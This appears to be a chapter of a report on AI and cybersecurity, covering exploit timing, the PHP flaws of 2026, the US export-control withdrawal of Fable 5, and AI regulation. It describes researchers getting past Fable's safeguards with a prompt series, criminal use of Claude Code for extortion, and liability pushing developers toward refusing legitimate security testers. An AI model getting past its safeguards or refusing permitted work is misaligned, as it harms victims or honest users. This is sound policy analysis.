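Several security companies measure how soon attacks follow. Google's Mandiant division investigates break-ins and reports its results in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) tracks flaws that attackers are known to have used, and Rapid7 (2026) counts serious new flaws with confirmed attacks. The 2018 figure in the table comes from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

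| Source | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher | Mean time to exploit | 63 days (2018) | −7 days (2025) |
| Garrity | Median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Garrity | Share of exploited flaws attacked by the day of publication | 28.9% (2025) | 23.4% (first half of 2026) |
| Rapid7 | Serious new flaws exploited | 71 (2024) | 146 (2025) |

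The negative number means that attacks came before the patch on average, but most could still have come after it. If attackers used four flaws 10 days after the patch and a fifth 75 days before it, the mean would be −7 days. Garrity's median is less sensitive to extreme cases, which is one reason the two measures look so different. Both cover only exploited flaws, a small minority of the total.

Defenders have meanwhile become slower to patch. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that the median time grew by 11 days in a year. AI probably isn't the main cause of the longer-term trend, since much of the change came before models were good at writing exploits. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI".

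### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, illustrate the race to fix flaws before attackers exploit them. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the security firm Calif found one using GPT-5.6 Sol, and another firm, Wiz, independently found both. *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled* (Krazit, 2026) dates the discovery to August. The companies tried to keep the flaws secret until PHP's maintainers could release fixes, but details leaked on 20 October, a day too early. Many websites went offline as a precaution.

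The security company CrowdSec used the leaked details to write a virtual patch, a firewall rule that blocks requests resembling the attack. The rule went live 3 hours and 47 minutes before PHP released its own fix on 21 October. By the time the fix came out, CrowdSec had blocked attempts from 18 internet addresses. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts earlier, to 17 October.

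Accounts differ on what followed. Arghire reported mass activity soon after the release. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) counted 1,187 addresses in five days but found no mass exploitation and no publicly confirmed break-in. Half of those addresses sent only one request, and no public exploit worked reliably on a standard installation. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* also reports no mass attacks, but it does report confirmed cases. Part of the disagreement may be over whether scanning counts as exploitation.

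The defence seems to have held at first, with some luck. It also depended on thousands of administrators doing dull work correctly. CrowdSec warned that after installing the update, they had to restart any PHP processes already running, which would otherwise keep using the old version.

### When finding a flaw can make things worse

A flaw that nobody knows about harms nobody, whereas a published fix can lead attackers to it, as in the Firefox experiment with GLM-5.3. Finding and fixing a flaw therefore reduces the expected share of systems exposed only if

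*e* × *s* < *a*

where *a* is the chance that attackers would have found the flaw on their own, *e* is the chance that they build an attack from the published fix, and *s* is the share of systems still without the fix when they do.

If *a* is 10%, *e* is 60% and 20% of systems are still unpatched, the expected exposure is 12%, slightly worse than leaving the flaw alone. If only 5% are unpatched, it drops to 3%. These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out leaks and attacks before the fix. But it shows why a large number of reports can increase exposure when users install updates slowly.

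It also explains why defenders can't stop looking for flaws. As attackers get better models, *a* rises. If it reached 50%, publishing the fix would be much safer than silence, even with 20% of systems unpatched. Calif and Wiz independently found the same PHP flaw, which suggests that *a* may already be high for some important software.

### Stopping an intruder without a patch

Kutscher reports that software exploits began only 32% of the intrusions whose entry point Mandiant identified in 2025, while voice phishing began 11%. Patching doesn't stop an intruder who has a stolen password, so Anthropic also recommends multi-factor authentication, stricter default settings and detailed logs. These measures make an attack harder even for an intruder with an excellent exploit.

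Defenders also need to respond quickly, because criminals who gain access often pass it to another group, such as a ransomware gang. Mandiant found that the median time for this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. If a security team leaves a minor malware alert until the afternoon, the second group may already have arrived. Backups that intruders can't reach from the main network limit the damage in that case.

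### Who gains in the end

Some argue that AI will eventually favour defenders because a developer can search code for flaws before releasing it, when no attacker has seen it, and one repair protects every customer who installs the new version. Anthropic expects models like Mythos to make software far more secure for this reason, but describes the period in which people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly as a new risk. OpenAI describes a "narrowing window" for defenders to prepare. Both companies sell the tools they urge defenders to buy, although Garrity, a critic of their publicity, also thinks giving defenders advanced models is more likely to help defenders than attackers.

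How long the transition lasts depends on how many new flaws developers add. If they add 100 serious flaws a month and remove 5% of the total, the total settles at 2,000, because 5% of 2,000 is 100. Removing 20% a month would bring it down to 500, but if AI also doubled the number of new flaws, it would settle at 1,000. Old routers and factory machines that nobody updates would keep their flaws whatever happened to new software, so the transition could last for decades there.

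Garrity offers some early evidence against the most alarming forecasts. The number of published flaws rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, but the number newly known to be exploited by only 10%. About 200 flaws came under attack within a month of publication, roughly as many as in earlier periods. Of 1,061 flaws that AI helped to find, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. But exploitation is often discovered months later, and the data end before open-weight models caught up with Mythos Preview. A fall in the share of flaws exploited is also not very reassuring if attackers never needed most of the additional flaws.

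Searching the same software repeatedly would give better evidence. If defenders are running out of flaws to fix, each new model should find fewer serious ones in code that an earlier model has searched and developers have repaired. The opposite has happened in at least one case so far. Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as it had in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. This could be the last large batch, or the next model could find hundreds more.

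Researchers would also need to compare the date of the first attack on each flaw with the share of systems that had installed the fix by then. If that share rises, defenders are gaining on attackers, even if attackers are getting faster. Anthropic's dashboard can't be used to measure this share, because it counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, whether or not anyone has installed it.

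## Government rules and orders

Companies set most of their own safeguards and can loosen them when customers complain, but governments can overrule these companies. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from all its customers three days after releasing it.

### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model that had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected security partners. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then got past Fable's safeguards with a series of prompts. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also spoke to US officials.

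On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

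On 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Meanwhile, Anthropic trained its stricter cyber classifier to block Amazon's technique. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

The U.S. government attached conditions when it lifted the export controls. According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and report them, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to disclose any malicious use of Fable or Mythos. Anthropic also publicly promised government testers early access to its strongest models and a "significant compute allocation". The law firm Spencer Fane notes that the exact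 terms remain undisclosed. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments or "should circumstances change".

### Conflicting accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed it and refused to fix it. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more powerful model. A White House official quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

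The White House may have had another motive. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

Anthropic's account is very different. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials first asked Anthropic to take Fable down within 90 minutes, without giving details, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a narrow technique that found a few minor flaws that were already known. When the company later tested other models, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and even Claude Haiku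 4.5 could write the demonstration exploit.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read a copy of the report that Anthropic shared with her. She told the Washington Examiner that the researchers had used publicly known flaws and flaws they had planted in their own code (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026). In her view, defenders need to use models in exactly this way, and the government misread the report.

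Her review supports Anthropic's description of what the researchers found, but it also exposes a weakness in the company's argument. If the test flaws were so easy that Haiku could exploit one, the test could not show what Fable would have done with the same prompts on a hard target. Someone would have to try the technique on flaws that only Mythos can find and see whether Fable finds them too. The government's claim that the jailbreak opened the model's full abilities needs the same evidence, which neither account includes.

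### Who decides that a safeguard is good enough

No published standard governed the decisions about whether Fable's safeguards were good enough. Anthropic decided on 9 June that they were, after thousands of hours of testing by its own staff, private firms and the American and British governments. The US Commerce Department decided three days later that they were not, then accepted improved safeguards on 30 June.

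In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Commerce what its criteria were, whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities, and who in the administration could restore access. At a July hearing reported by S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the responsible Commerce official, said other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks", and that a different part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), carries out such assessments.

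It is also unclear whether Commerce had the legal power to act. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Fable's users send prompts and get answers but never receive its weights, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities from its answers through distillation. The essay responds that the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt finished programs, even though people can reverse-engineer those too. Rozenshtein found the legal theory at least plausible, but thought Congress should set standards and a process if the government is going to switch models off.

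Anthropic objected that if one narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, its rivals could not release any new models either. This is probably true, since the UK's AI Security Institute had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested. A workable rule would have to state how serious a jailbreak must be to trigger a recall. Anthropic and its partners are drafting a scale to measure severity, but the companies writing it would also be subject to it.

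Anthropic says it wants the government to have legal power to block unsafe models. However, Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that a draft bill the company had circulated to lawmakers could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now.

### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and to report serious incidents. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to restrict or withdraw a model.

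A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. It names cyber offence and harmful manipulation among four risks that every signatory must examine. Cyber offence covers models that make large, sophisticated attacks much easier, for instance by automating the search for security flaws. Harmful manipulation means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion or deception. Signatories must define in advance how much risk they will accept, test the model against that limit and report to the Commission's AI Office. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the Act.

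The developer therefore makes the first judgement about acceptable risk in Europe too. The main difference from the Fable case is that the regulator's powers and the possible penalties are written down.

Since 2 February 2025, the Act has also banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's decisions and cause significant harm. Most of the influence campaigns described earlier would be hard to punish under this ban, because few people saw them and nobody measured any harm.

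The labelling rules apply from 2 August 2026. Developers must make AI-generated text, images, audio and video detectable by machine, although EU negotiators agreed to give systems already on the market until 2 December 2026. Organisations must disclose any deepfakes they publish, as well as AI-written text on matters of public interest. The text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. LKM Company, the French agency with about 70 fake local news sites, could avoid the text rule by paying an editor to read the articles. If it labelled the articles instead, readers would learn that AI had written them but not that a client might have paid for them.

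According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, the scope of the Act's duty to report serious incidents is legally uncertain, and OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public software repository. A company that interprets "serious incident" narrowly can keep the regulator from learning about misuse that stopped just short of a disaster.

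### Voluntary commitments in Washington

American federal rules are much looser on paper. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government a model up to 30 days before release. Fable became its first test a week later. Kessler told Congress that companies now know Commerce has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part, so the framework is less voluntary than it looks. The framework was still confidential in September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it.

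On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred name for AI). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they have since accepted. By 31 December, each company must form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

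These commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. Each company also writes the standards that its auditor will presumably check it against, so an audit could catch a company that ignores its own rules but would be less useful if those rules were too weak.

### State laws and bills in Congress

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. California defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

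The 2025 attacks in which a criminal used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations would fall far short of the threshold. If all 17 had paid the highest demand of $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1% of the threshold. A person also directed the attacks throughout. The penalties are modest too. According to IAPP, the state laws cap them at between $1 million and $3 million, whereas an early federal draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have allowed up to $1 million per violation per day.

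*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more ambitious proposals before Congress, none of which had become law by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies on independent organisations to check developers and sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version, as summarised by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), defines a "critical safety incident" as stolen model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, or a model that deceives its developer. Everyday fraud and hacking by customers would not qualify. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

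The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside companies and require models to meet government standards. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. Its weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect. In 2026, open-weight models matched a restricted Anthropic model in about five months, so an attacker could have the abilities of today's best models well before the measures apply.

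| Measure | Misuse by customers | Open-weight models | Influence operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Developers must assess and reduce the risk | Covered if capable enough | Large-scale manipulation, plus labelling |
| White House accord | Depends on each company's controls | Only those from the six signatories | No specific commitment |
| California and New York laws | Catastrophic harm only | Covered above a computing threshold | Not covered |
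| FRONTIER Act | Independent checks of developers | Mainly before release | Probably not |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Mainly before release | Probably not |
| SAFE AI Act | Government tests and standards | Mainly before release | Probably not |

The entries for the three bills are partly inferences from how the bills would work, and could change if the bills are amended. A power to block a release matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them after release. The three bills probably don't cover influence operations, because they focus on dangerous abilities, and almost any language model can write a political post.

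### Free speech and political content

The First Amendment to the US Constitution would make it difficult for Congress to restrict AI-written disinformation, because it protects much false speech and some anonymous speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court sided with a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. A law against AI-written posts under invented names would have to exempt people who, like her, express their own political views anonymously.

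In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-generated election content because it violated the First Amendment. The judge also rejected a second law that required large platforms to remove such material, because federal law shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

Governments have more freedom to regulate money and foreign involvement. American law bars foreign nationals from spending on elections and requires many agents of foreign governments to register. These rules target the hidden sponsors of influence operations. To enforce them, prosecutors need to know who is paying, which even OpenAI's investigators often can't determine.

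The First Amendment restricts governments but not private companies. Anthropic, for example, can ban fake personas in its usage policy without court approval. This is one reason that usage policies and platform rules provide most of the protection against covert campaigns in the United States.

### Developers and models out of reach

The Commerce Department could stop Fable within hours because the model ran on an American company's servers. It couldn't do the same with Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, because export controls restrict only what leaves the United States.

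The EU's rules apply to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based, but fines are hard to collect from a company with no European office or customers. Regulators can press hosting sites and cloud companies to stop offering a model, but they can't delete the copies people already have.

Regulators also depend on developers for much of their evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI and found that a developer could release its model anyway if CAISI missed the deadline. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on CAISI's staff and tools. As a hypothetical example, if five companies each released four major models a year and a proper test took a month, CAISI would have 20 months of testing to do each year. A team that could run only one test at a time would have to allow some models'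 release without a proper test or rely on the companies' own results.

### Punishing attackers or making developers pay

Some people would rather punish those who misuse AI than regulate the technology itself. The computer scientist Andrew Ng made this argument in 2024 against an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and said the law should regulate applications. Hacking, fraud and extortion are already crimes, whatever software the criminal uses. Prosecution also does not restrict honest users, as a classifier does when it blocks security testers.

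Prosecution works when the police can reach the attacker. A Tokyo court convicted a man in 2024 of creating malware with the help of chatbots and gave him a suspended sentence. American prosecutors charged 13 Russians in 2018 over the Internet Research Agency's disinformation campaign, but none has stood trial in the United States. Russia doesn't extradite its citizens, and a government is unlikely to prosecute its own spies.

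A small chance of arrest also means that punishments must be larger to deter attackers. In the earlier example, an AI-assisted attack stayed profitable unless the expected penalty exceeded $150. If the police catch one attempt in 1,000, the punishment has to cost the attacker more than $150,000. If they catch one in 100,000, it has to cost more than $15 million, which no court could impose on a teenager.

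If attackers can't pay, victims may want compensation from the developer. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of AI, has written a model bill for strict liability, under which a developer would owe damages even if it had taken reasonable care. The institute argues that this would encourage developers to make models safe before release. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that general-purpose models can be dangerous whatever their intended use, so their developers should have wider duties of care.

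Strict liability could also make developers refuse too many requests. In the earlier example of a verified tester asking for an exploit, answering caused $100 of harm on average and brought $495 of benefit. If the developer earns $5 from the request and has to pay for the harm, it loses $95 by answering, so it will refuse unless it can charge the tester much more. A bank's security team might pay the higher price, but a volunteer who maintains free software probably couldn't.

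The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, such as an agent breaking into the wrong company during a test. It would not clearly cover a customer who deliberately uses a model to break into a company.

Under ordinary negligence law, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, which gives it less reason to refuse honest testers. A victim would still have to prove which model the attacker used, and some attackers use several. The court would then have to decide how good the developer's safeguards should have been, without an agreed standard.
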